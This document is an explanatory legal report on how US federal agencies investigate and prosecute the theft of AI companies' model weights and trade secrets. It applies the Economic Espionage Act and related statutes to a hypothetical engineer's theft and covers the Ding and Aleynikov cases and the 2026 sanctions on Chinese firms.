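# Federal Enforcement Against the Theft of AI Companies' Trade Secrets and Model Weights

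## What can be stolen from an AI company, and who investigates it

In the United States, a company whose trade secrets are stolen can sue the thief, and since Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) in 1996, federal prosecutors have also been able to bring criminal charges. AI companies are now a prominent target. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a news agency's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, lists China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as sources of the threat. People disagree about how much public money should be spent on pursuing such thefts, and the answer depends partly on what thieves can take and who can pursue them.

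### What the companies keep secret

The most valuable item a thief can take from an AI company is usually a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

Besides the weights, a thief can take the source code for training and running models, the training methods and data, the designs of chips and data centres, and the company's plans. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, adds system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Knowledge of what does not work is valuable because failed experiments are expensive, and a rival who knows which ideas failed can skip them. Even the fact that a company has reached some capability can be a valuable secret.

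A thief can use stolen model weights much sooner than stolen documents about how to build a training system. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who also has the model's architecture (the arrangement in which the weights go) and some code can run the model at once, without repeating the training. Using the documents requires buying the chips, writing the software and getting thousands of machines to work together, and a lot of what makes such a system work never gets written down.

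Know-how stays useful longer than weights. Weights belong to one model, which loses value as better models appear, and the thief cannot learn from them how to build the next one. If agents catch a document thief early, they may prevent most of the harm, because no rival system has been built yet. An arrest does much less once weights have gone abroad, because the recipient can keep copying and running them.

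### How secrets get out

The simplest method of theft is for an insider to copy files. Security specialists call any unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation's systems exfiltration, and it is easier for an employee who already has legitimate access. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, took more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI infrastructure.

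Outsiders can also try to recruit or seduce an insider. An engineer in Google's AI division told the *Times* that a woman approached him at a New York gym, claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him that she was most likely a spy. According to IANS, a member of that team estimated that suspected honey-trap incidents had nearly doubled in a year. This is one person's estimate of suspected incidents, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all warned their employees about the problem in 2026. Their advice includes keeping away from people they don't know at conferences and not having a drink by themselves at a hotel bar.

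A network intrusion doesn't require an insider. The attacker gets in with a stolen password, a software flaw or a supplier's access, then moves through the company's systems towards whatever is worth taking. A company can watch for a terabyte leaving a data centre and slow the transfer, but a few hundred pages of design documents can go unnoticed in ordinary traffic.

Physical eavesdropping captures conversations, including plans that nobody has put in a file. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty.

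Unlike the other methods, mass querying of a public model does not require entering the company's premises or systems. The user sends the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The original weights stay with the company, and lawyers disagree about whether this is theft.

It is hard to say how often any of this happens. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at contractors with access to classified information, identified roughly 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to a little over 22,000. Both sets of figures, reported by IANS, cover cleared defence contractors and universities, so they provide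 little information about AI companies in particular.

### What makes a secret a trade secret

Under the EEA (18 U.S.C. § 1839), a trade secret is business, scientific or technical information of almost any kind, in any form, that meets two conditions. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means.

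Weights fit this definition well.

- **Information.** The statute covers programs, codes and compilations, and it does not matter how the owner stores them. A file of numbers qualifies.
- **Reasonable measures.** This depends on the company's conduct. Access limits, encryption, logging and confidentiality agreements all help. A company that let every contractor download its weights would have a problem, and one that published them would have no secret left.
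- **Value from secrecy.** A developer of a closed model earns money by selling access to it. If the weights leaked, anyone with the hardware could sell the same service without having paid for the training. Old weights are worth less than new ones, but the statute counts potential value as well.
- **Not readily ascertainable.** An ordinary user sees a model's answers, and nobody can simply read the underlying numbers off them. Distillation yields a model that behaves similarly, with different numbers inside.

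Hattingh considers weights very likely to be core trade secrets, and that seems right for any closed model under decent security. Less tangible items, such as research ideas and business plans, are more doubtful. The definition of a trade secret is so broad that a company can argue that it covers nearly anything the company would rather not disclose, and Hattingh points out that often only a court can settle the question. Because trade secrets are not registered as patents are, a prosecutor who brings a case over a research idea or a business plan may not learn until trial whether it qualifies.

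### Who does what

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates most of these thefts. Its counterintelligence agents look for foreign spies and its cyber agents trace intrusions, and a theft from an AI company can easily involve both. US Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts, bring the charges. The most important district for these cases is the one that covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley. The Justice Department's National Security Division oversees cases that involve a foreign government. Department policy requires its approval before anyone files a charge of economic espionage, the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) offence of stealing secrets to benefit a foreign state.

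The Commerce Department has agents in the export enforcement office of its Bureau of Industry and Security. They enforce the rules on what technology may leave the country, regardless of who owns it. In March 2026, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment over an alleged plot to send high-performance servers to China. The charge concerned the servers' destination and did not require the theft of a secret. The State and Treasury Departments act mainly when no American court can reach the thief. They administer sanctions, which can cut a foreign person or firm off from American banks and customers.

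### The task forces

The Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023, and for a time it coordinated agencies with overlapping duties. According to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, the National Security Division and the Bureau of Industry and Security led it, and it brought in the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 US Attorneys' Offices in 12 metropolitan regions. Its declared focus, quoted in the National Law Review's *DOJ and Commerce Department Launch Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, was criminal violations of export laws. However, Hals (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies*, reports that it also coordinated the Ding case, which was about trade secrets.

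The strike force had charged 25 cases by the end of 2024, but it appears to have been disbanded since. Six people told the *Times* that the Trump administration closed it. In a reply to the newspaper, as quoted by IANS, a White House official cited "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" and did not dispute the closure.

Every agency in the Disruptive Technology Strike Force can still open a case now that the strike force has closed. The Justice Department's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit* called it "an interagency law enforcement effort", and its FBI, Homeland Security and Commerce agents used their own agencies' powers, which they kept when it ended. The closure did end the standing arrangement that put export agents, FBI agents and prosecutors onto the same cases. That may be a real loss, because coordination was already a weak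 point. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

Two newer bodies have confusingly similar names. (Both say "super intelligence" because a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term for AI in official documents.)

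President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead it. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes Trump describing its task as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America in the lead. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes the first meeting, on 15 October. The members adopted a charter, which gave them until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and commissioned a report on AI's risks. They discussed no new laws or rules. Defence undersecretary Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system through which AI companies report breaches,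 hacks and other problems. None of these announced tasks includes the power to search, subpoena or arrest, but the reporting system could help investigators a great deal by alerting them to thefts they would otherwise not hear about.

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), it will set priorities and write rules for prosecuting AI crimes, and serve as the department's main link to the White House body. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes its job as coordinating both criminal and civil enforcement. Prosecutors run the task force, so it can pursue indictments, which the White House body cannot do.

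It is less clear whether the task force will spend much time on thefts *from* AI companies. According to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the launch statement mentions safeguarding critical technologies, but the offenders it lists are foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. The task force's next public step was to issue guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' internal controls, described in the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026). That guidance deals with AI companies as possible defendants rather than as victims of theft. The task force could still take up trade-secret cases, but so far it does not look like a replacement for the strike force.

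### From referral to verdict

A criminal case usually begins inside the company, when security staff notice a strange download or a worrying approach. They investigate and decide whether to call the FBI. They may decide not to, because a referral means sharing sensitive details with outsiders and perhaps admitting to customers that something went wrong. The government has been trying to make referrals easier. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies that include help with vetting personnel.

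If the FBI opens an investigation, the government can use powers that no company has. Agents can get a judge's warrant to search a home, a laptop or an online account, and prosecutors can use a grand jury to demand records and testimony. When agents need to move fast, perhaps because the suspect has booked a flight, prosecutors can file a complaint, which is a short statement of the charge with a sworn account of the evidence. A magistrate judge who finds probable cause in the complaint can issue an arrest warrant. A felony case then normally needs an indictment, for which at least 12 grand jurors must agree that there is probable cause. Prosecutors can also skip the complaint and start with an indictment.

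Charges often grow after that. Hals reports that Ding was first indicted in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets, that a later indictment expanded the charges, and that an 11-day trial ended in January 2026 with guilty verdicts on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft. The case took almost two years from first indictment to verdict, even with the victim cooperating. At trial, the government must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt to a unanimous jury. Even after a guilty verdict, the judge can enter an acquittal if the evidence was too weak to support it, a power that became important in Ding's case in August 2026.

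In a civil suit, the company decides whether to sue, pays for the case and can settle whenever it likes. It usually sues under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the 2016 law that opened the federal courts to owners of trade secrets. It only has to show that its version is more likely true than not. It can win money and a court order against using the secret, which may be what it wants most. But it cannot have anyone arrested, and its lawyers must get most of their evidence by requesting it from the other side under court rules. A suit can work well against a former employee with a house in California, but it is close to useless against a foreign intelligence service or an engineer who has left the country for good. In a prosecution, taxpayers bear most of the cost, but the company gives up control and cannot call the case off once prosecutors have charged someone.

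### The question in dispute

The dispute is whether public agencies should spend money and agents' time pursuing thefts from some of the richest companies in the world. Supporters of public enforcement argue that the harm reaches well beyond the owners. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for Washington to treat the security of the leading AI labs as a national security responsibility. Others would leave protection mainly to the companies, which own the secrets and control access to them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies already recruit from the intelligence services. Critics of broad criminal enforcement think it does damage of its own by making engineers who change jobs or have ties abroad fear prison.

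## The criminal laws that apply

Prosecutors who charge someone with stealing model weights have to use statutes that Congress wrote for other kinds of theft. How well each statute fits depends on the details, so this section applies them all to one hypothetical case. Suppose an engineer at an American AI company has valid access to the weights of its best model because she works on the software that runs it. In San Francisco, she copies the weights to a private cloud account. A month later she resigns and joins a privately owned start-up abroad that wants to sell a competing service.

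### The two crimes in the Economic Espionage Act

The EEA's two crimes are economic espionage, in section 1831 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, and theft of trade secrets, in section 1832. The table compares them, based on the statutory text in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and, for the fines, the Congressional Research Service's guide *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
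|---|---|---|
| What the thief must take | Any trade secret | A trade secret connected with some product or service in commerce across state or national borders, or meant for such commerce |
| Who must stand to benefit | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one | Anyone except the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any kind | Economic |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intends it or knows that it will follow | Intends it |
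| State of mind about harm to the owner | Irrelevant | Intends it or knows that it will follow |
| Longest prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |
| Largest fine for a person | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if higher | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if higher |
| Largest fine for an organisation | The highest of $10 million, three times the secret's value and twice the gain or loss | The highest of $5 million, three times the secret's value and twice the gain or loss |

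An organisation can be fined up to three times the value of the secret it stole, and that value includes the research costs it avoided. If a rival would have had to spend $500 million to reproduce a stolen model, a court could fine it $1.5 billion.

### What counts as taking

The copying is easy to establish in the engineer's case. Both sections cover copying, downloading, uploading and sending a secret without authorisation, as well as ordinary stealing and fraud. Covering copying matters because a company whose weights are copied still has its own set, so it has not lost them in the everyday sense. The engineer's upload qualifies because she had permission to work with the weights but not to put them in her own account.

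The weights must also be a trade secret. A closed model's weights almost certainly are if the company guarded them, but a defence lawyer might argue that hundreds of the defendant's colleagues had the same access. A 2013 case about Goodyear's tyre-assembly machines, described by the Congressional Research Service, weakens that argument. Goodyear had fenced its factory, screened visitors and made them sign confidentiality agreements. The appeals court held that a jury could find these precautions reasonable, and that a company need not hide machines from its own employees who need them for their work.

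It is also a crime to receive, buy or possess a trade secret while knowing that someone took it without authorisation. The start-up's founder commits this crime if he loads the engineer's files knowing that the engineer took them without authorisation. Prosecutors can also charge insiders with possession. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Donald Olgado*, the defendant had downloaded several thousand files from his employer, Applied Materials, to an external drive, and the government argued that he wanted to copy one of the company's products for a spin-off. The jury convicted him on eleven counts of possessing stolen trade secrets.

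The Justice Department has argued that even memorising a secret can count as taking it. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, but an engineer can easily memorise a training recipe. The EEA does not stop people from using the skill and knowledge they lawfully gained in a job, and without a record of copying it is hard to show a jury that an engineer used a memorised secret rather than that general skill and knowledge. The department's manual, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, suggests that a company without evidence of theft may do better to sue first and return to the prosecutors if it finds more evidence.

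### What the thief must have intended

Under section 1832, prosecutors must show that the engineer knew what she was taking, intended someone other than the company to profit from it, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the company.

Her new job is good evidence that she meant someone to profit. Nobody actually has to make money, and the intended beneficiary can be the thief herself. But a person who intends no economic gain for anyone does not commit this crime, so it may not cover someone who posts weights on the internet because he believes AI should belong to everybody. Prosecutors could reply that he meant other people to build businesses on them, but they would have to prove it.

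To prove the element of harm, prosecutors need not show malice, only that the thief was practically certain of causing the owner "some disadvantage", according to the House committee that reported the bill in 1996. They need not show an actual loss either, so they can bring a case when agents recover the files before anyone has used them. Ding told Google's investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). An engineer who gives that explanation is contesting the elements of both profit and harm.

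Courts disagree about whether the thief must know that the information is a trade secret. In 2009 a federal trial judge in California agreed with Dongfan Chung, an engineer on trial for economic espionage, that the government had to prove he knew this. In 2023 the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states held that Xiaorong You, a chemist, only had to know that the information was proprietary. The difference could decide a case about a half-formed research idea that colleagues discussed over lunch, but it hardly matters for weights, since anyone who works with them knows that they are valuable and that the company guards them.

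### When a foreign government benefits

The engineer's new employer is foreign, but that alone does not support a charge of economic espionage, so the charge fails on the facts so far. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1839, a company is a foreign instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it. A foreign agent must likewise be an officer, employee, proxy or other representative of a foreign government.

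An economic espionage charge would be possible if a ministry owned most of the start-up, or if the engineer offered the weights to a state laboratory. She would not have to want the government to benefit, as long as she knew it would. The benefit can be economic, strategic or reputational, so prestige alone would be enough. Government grants to the start-up are a harder case, because "sponsors" is a vague word and a jury would have to decide how much money makes the sponsorship substantial.

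The economic espionage law may be narrower in practice than its text suggests. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers California, where most of the leading AI companies are. A comment on its model jury instruction, *Economic Espionage*, recommends the instruction for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity", words that do not appear in the statute. A defendant who hoped to please a foreign government but took no orders from it can argue that the law was not meant to cover his conduct.

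### Failed thefts, accomplices and conduct abroad

Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed crime. An attempt requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. If the company's software had blocked the engineer's upload halfway, prosecutors could still charge her with attempt.

Prosecutors could probably charge her even if the security team had replaced the weights with random numbers. Appeals courts in 1998 and 2002 held that an attempted theft does not require a real trade secret, because guilt depends on what the defendant believes the circumstances to be. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction adds that the belief must be reasonable. Another appeals court expressed some doubt in 2002 about whether a defendant is guilty if he tries to sell public information because he does not understand what a trade secret is. These rules allow agents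 to run undercover operations in which they offer a buyer worthless files instead of risking the real ones.

A conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people and an act by one of them to carry it out. If a founder asked an engineer to bring her employer's model weights and she then opened a cloud account for them, both could be charged before any file had moved.

Section 1837 extends the EEA to conduct outside the United States if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed an act in furtherance of the crime in the United States. The engineer copied the weights in San Francisco, so the Act applies whatever her nationality, even though she later left the country. If she were a French citizen in the company's Paris office, copying from a server in Ireland, prosecutors would have to find some such act that took place in the United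 States. Jurisdiction also does not guarantee an arrest, because the person indicted may be in a country that will never extradite her.

### Forfeiture, secrecy and the right to report

A court that convicts the engineer must order her to compensate the company. The government can also take property that she used in the crime or gained from it. This could include her laptop, a signing bonus and any shares that the start-up gave her in return for the weights.

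Companies sometimes hesitate to report a theft because they fear that a public trial will reveal the secret. Congress had this concern in mind, according to the Department of Justice's *Confidentiality*, a page of guidance for prosecutors. Section 1835 requires the judge to make whatever orders are necessary and appropriate to keep the secret, and prosecutors can appeal an order to disclose it without waiting for the verdict. Since 2016, under the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* and the provisions printed with it, a judge must also let the owner explain under seal why the information should stay confidential before ordering anyone to reveal it. Giving the secret to prosecutors does not end its legal protection.

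These rules reduce the risk but do not remove it, because they must be consistent with the ordinary rules of evidence and procedure, and a defendant who disputes that something was secret needs to see it. Weights are easier to protect at trial than documents because witnesses can explain what the file is without displaying its numbers.

The EEA also gives employees immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover giving the secret to a journalist or breaking into a system to get it.

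### Who can approve a charge

A US Attorney's office can charge theft of trade secrets under section 1832 on its own authority, though the Department of Justice's binding manual for federal prosecutors urges them to consult the department's computer-crime specialists. *Economic Espionage*, part of the same manual, says an economic espionage charge needs approval from the head of the National Security Division. The underlying regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, also allows the Attorney General, the Deputy Attorney General or the head of the Criminal Division to approve a charge.

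The manual also says that the EEA "is not intended to criminalize every theft of trade secrets". It tells prosecutors to consider the scope of the crime, any foreign government's involvement, the economic injury, the type of secret, how effective a civil suit would be and whether the case would deter others. The engineer's case looks strong by these standards because the weights are very valuable and a civil judgment would be hard to enforce against someone who has moved abroad. A departing employee who kept some slides would be a poor candidate for prosecution, even if the slides qualified as a trade secret.

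### The Aleynikov case and models that never leave the laboratory

Sergey Aleynikov's case closely resembles the engineer's. He wrote code for the high-frequency trading system of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. According to *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, he was the highest-paid of the 25 programmers in his group, earning $400,000 a year. A Chicago start-up called Teza offered him more than $1 million to help build a trading system. On his last day at Goldman, in June 2009, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's code to a server in Germany. He then deleted his command history and the program he had used to encrypt the files. The FBI arrested him a month later, a jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

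The appeals court reversed the conviction because section 1832 then required the secret to relate to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. The trial judge had thought this covered Goldman's system, since the bank built it to trade on markets across the country. The appeals judges instead read "placed in" as referring to products already on the market and "produced for" as referring to products on their way there. They reasoned that if "produced for" simply meant "useful for commerce", "placed in" would have added nothing. Goldman never planned to sell or license the system, and its profits depended on nobody else having it, so the theft, though dishonest, was not a crime under section 1832.

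This strange result left some of the most valuable secrets with the least protection. Judge Guido Calabresi agreed with the outcome but doubted that Congress had meant to exempt such conduct, and he asked it to revisit the law. Within the year, Congress passed the *Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012*, which replaced the disputed phrase with "a product or service used in or intended for use in" commerce. Orrick's *President Obama Signs into Law the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act* (2013) reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy, said Goldman's code would now qualify because it belonged to a trading system "used in interstate commerce every day". New York prosecutors charged Aleynikov under state law, and the state's highest court upheld a conviction in 2018.

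The amendment is important for AI because the leading companies use some models internally that they have not released. Under the old wording, a thief could have argued that such a model was like Goldman's trading system. That argument is usually weak under the new wording. A model that the company plans to release is "intended for use" in commerce. A model that it will never release may still write code or generate training data for a product sold nationwide, in which case the model's weights relate to that product.

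Some doubt remains about whether a model with no commercial purpose, such as one trained only to study how a dangerous ability develops, meets the commerce requirement. The law firm Littler, in *Understanding the New Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012*, considers internal software protected if it is part of the company's products or services. A pure research model might not meet that condition. Prosecutors could answer that the experiments guide the design of models on sale, which would often be true. If the thief took the model for a foreign government, the question would not matter, because section 1831 has no commerce requirement.

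### Why the computer-crime law misses many insiders

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of Title 18, is the main federal law against hacking. It punishes people who obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their access. The maximum for a first offence is usually one year in prison, rising to five if the motive was commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000.

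A charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would probably fail against an engineer who was allowed to open the files he took. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a Georgia police sergeant, Nathan Van Buren, who had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, but only for police work. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, even though his purpose was improper. A person exceeds authorised access by getting information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files, folders or databases.

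The majority worried that if breaking a rule on computer use were a federal crime, an employee who read the news on an office laptop could be a criminal. Lower courts had already reached the same conclusion in cases about stolen business information. In 2010, the trial judge dismissed the computer-fraud charge against Aleynikov because Goldman had given him access to the code, and the government did not appeal. The Department of Justice charged Ding, who also had valid access, with only the two EEA crimes.

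The company's security arrangements can change the answer. If it lets engineers send questions to the model but keeps the weights in a store that only a few people can open, an engineer who borrows a colleague's password to enter that store has accessed files that are off limits to her. So has an engineer who logs in after the company has closed her account. The Supreme Court left open whether a written policy is enough to put files off limits or whether a technical barrier, such as a password, is needed. A company that wants the protection of this statute would be wise not to rely on a policy.

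The same act makes it a more serious offence to obtain national-security information, but this covers only material that the government has formally determined needs protection, along with certain nuclear data. A private company's weights do not qualify merely because they are important.

### Wire fraud, eavesdropping and foreign agents

Wire fraud (section 1343) carries up to 20 years in prison, more than economic espionage does. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant schemed to obtain money or property by deception and used an electronic communication across state or national borders to carry out the scheme. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that confidential business information counts as property. In that case, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter had passed on the contents of his columns before publication so that others could trade on them. The court held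 that he had deceived his employer by pretending to keep its information confidential while he exploited it.

On that reasoning, the engineer's conduct probably qualifies. She signed a confidentiality agreement and kept using her access while she planned to break the agreement, and her upload almost certainly crossed a state line. Because fraud, unlike theft, requires deception, the charge is much stronger if she also lied, for example by inventing a project to justify copying the files, and weaker if she copied them on impulse and never misled anyone.

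An older law, the National Stolen Property Act, bans moving stolen goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Second Circuit threw out Aleynikov's conviction on this charge too, because code is not "goods" and he had taken nothing physical from the bank. A year later the same court upheld the conviction of Samarth Agrawal, a trader at the bank Société Générale. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code* explains that he had printed thousands of pages of trading code. Orrick's *Printing Hard Copies of Stolen Source Code* (2013) quotes the judges' admission that there was "little to distinguish" the two men morally. The engineer's upload does not qualify. Taking one of the company's own drives might, but the *Aleynikov* decision did not settle whether a stolen disc or thumb drive would count.

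Section 2511, which bans intercepting communications, carries up to five years in prison. It covers secretly listening to or recording conversations that the speakers reasonably expect to be private, the kind of conduct prosecutors allege against Alfozan. Courts generally require the interception to happen during the communication, so copying stored files is not enough. The engineer would commit this offence if she used a hidden microphone to record a meeting she did not attend. Federal law normally lets people record meetings they take part in, but not in order to commit a crime such as stealing trade secrets.

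Section 951 makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General, and carries up to ten years in prison. It is separate from the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which mostly concerns lobbying and public relations. Section 951 does not require a trade secret or a theft, so an agent who spends a year befriending engineers for a foreign intelligence service can be guilty without obtaining any files. Prosecutors must prove that the person agreed to work under a government's direction or control. Sharing the government's aims is not enough, as the federal appeals court for Virginia explained in a 2021 case about a businessman accused of secretly working for Turkey. The engineer answers to a private start-up, so this charge fails unless a foreign official was giving her instructions while she was still in California.

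### The engineer and an outside hacker

Now suppose the thief is an officer of a foreign intelligence service who has never visited the United States. He tricks an employee into revealing a password, enters the company's network from his country's capital and copies the weights to a server run by his government.

The computer-crime law covers a foreign hacker who breaks in remotely, since nobody authorised him to be there. The economic espionage law also covers him if investigators can prove who he is and whom he works for. Because he is not American, section 1837 requires an act inside the United States. Prosecutors would point to the commands he ran on the company's American machines, or to any American server he rented to hide his tracks. They have charged foreign officials over remote intrusions before, including five Chinese military officers in 2014. The foreign-agent charge does not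 apply, because it requires him to act as an agent within the United States.

If he were instead a freelance criminal who planned to sell the weights to the highest bidder, the natural charge would be theft of trade secrets rather than economic espionage.

| Charge and longest prison term | Engineer with valid access | What would change her answer | Hacker working for a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
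| Theft of trade secrets (10 years) | Fits | She meant nobody to profit, or the model has no link to any product or service in commerce | Fits if he means someone to profit, such as a state-owned company |
| Economic espionage (15 years) | Fails, because the start-up is private | A government controls the start-up, or she knows that a government will benefit | Fits if prosecutors can prove his link to the state |
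| Computer fraud (usually 1 or 5 years) | Probably fails, because she could already open the files | She used a colleague's password or got past a technical barrier | Fits |
| Wire fraud (20 years) | Probably fits | She deceived nobody | Fits, because he obtained the password by a trick; less clear if he had only exploited a software flaw |
| Moving stolen goods (10 years) | Fails, because she took nothing physical | She carried out a company drive | Fails |
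| Intercepting communications (5 years) | Fails, because the files were in storage | She hid a microphone in a meeting room | Fails unless he also listened to live calls or meetings |
| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent (10 years) | Fails, because no government directed her | She took instructions from a foreign official while in the United States | Fails while he stays abroad |

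## Sanctions, export controls and court orders

The engineer's new employer can ignore an American indictment as long as its staff stay out of countries that would extradite them. It can less easily ignore a bank that refuses its payments or a supplier that stops shipping it chips. The federal government can cause either without a conviction, and it usually has to prove much less than it would at a trial.

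| Tool | Who decides | What they must find | What it does | How the target can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions for trade-secret theft | The President, acting through the State and Treasury Departments | A foreign person knowingly took part in or benefited from significant theft, or gave it significant support | Freezes American assets, among other penalties | Petition the Treasury or sue |
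| Sanctions for cyber theft | The Treasury, after consulting the State and Justice Departments | Reason to believe that the person carried out serious cyber theft or knowingly used what it yielded | Freezes American assets | Petition the Treasury or sue |
| Entity List | A committee of officials from several departments | Reasonable cause to believe that the firm acts, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests | Makes suppliers get a licence, which officials often refuse | Ask the committee; courts can do little |
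| Export licensing | The Commerce Department | The rules cover the item, buyer or destination | Blocks the export; violators face fines | Appeal within the department; contest a fine before an administrative judge |
| Injunction | A federal judge, at the Attorney General's request | More likely than not, someone is breaking the EEA or is about to | Orders the defendant to stop | Defend the suit and appeal |

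### Sanctions for trade-secret theft

U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (PAIPA) (2023) requires the President to report at least once a year on any foreign person who, the President determines, has "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must have occurred on or after 5 January 2023, the day the Act became law. It must also be reasonably likely to result in, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

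The act defines "knowingly" to include people who should have known, so a foreign company that hires an engineer who arrives with a complete set of Google's designs cannot protect itself by not asking about them. The act also covers anyone who gave the theft significant financial, material or technological support. That clause does not contain the word "knowingly", and the act does not define "significant". The sanctions can also extend to companies that a sanctioned party owns or controls, and to the chief executives and directors of sanctioned companies.

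The President must impose at least five of twelve possible penalties on a sanctioned company. The harshest freezes all its property under U.S. jurisdiction and forbids Americans to deal with it. Others restrict large loans, foreign exchange, government contracts or visas for its officers. A sanctioned individual always faces an asset freeze and a visa ban. The President can waive the penalties in the national interest, but must give Congress the reasons within 15 days. The act expires in January 2030.

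The act counts anyone in the United States as a US person, so the government cannot use it against a thief such as Linwei Ding while he is in the country. It is mainly useful against people abroad who pay for stolen secrets or build businesses on them.

The government first used it on 24 February 2026, in a case that fit that pattern. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams, an Australian, had stolen eight exploits for unpatched software flaws from his employer, an American defence contractor. He had pleaded guilty in an American court the previous October. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) lists the targets as Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian exploit broker, his company Matrix, which trades as Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the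 United Arab Emirates. Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-of-Its-Kind Sanctions* interprets the joint action by three departments as a sign of broader trade-secret enforcement to come.

### The sanctions of October 2026

The second use, on 19 October 2026, was the first to involve AI. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) names the five targets. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded in 2023. Another was the management company of MiraclePlus, a Beijing incubator that gives early-stage startups money and coaching in return for shares. The other three were two venture funds that MiraclePlus manages and a company that one of the funds wholly owns.

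The State Department put Zhisuan on the list for knowingly taking part in or benefiting from the theft, and MiraclePlus for supporting it. According to the department, Ding told MiraclePlus about his experience with Google's internal systems and promoted his company's ability to replicate Google's AI infrastructure in China. MiraclePlus then gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The department listed the other three only because of their ties to MiraclePlus.

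OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, sets out the penalties. They freeze the targets' property under American control and ban foreign-exchange dealings, bank transfers, large loans and significant investments that involve them. The freeze makes most of the other penalties redundant, since an American bank that may not deal with a fund at all already cannot lend it $10 million. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that the Treasury gave people until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus and its three related entities, but Zhisuan got no such period.

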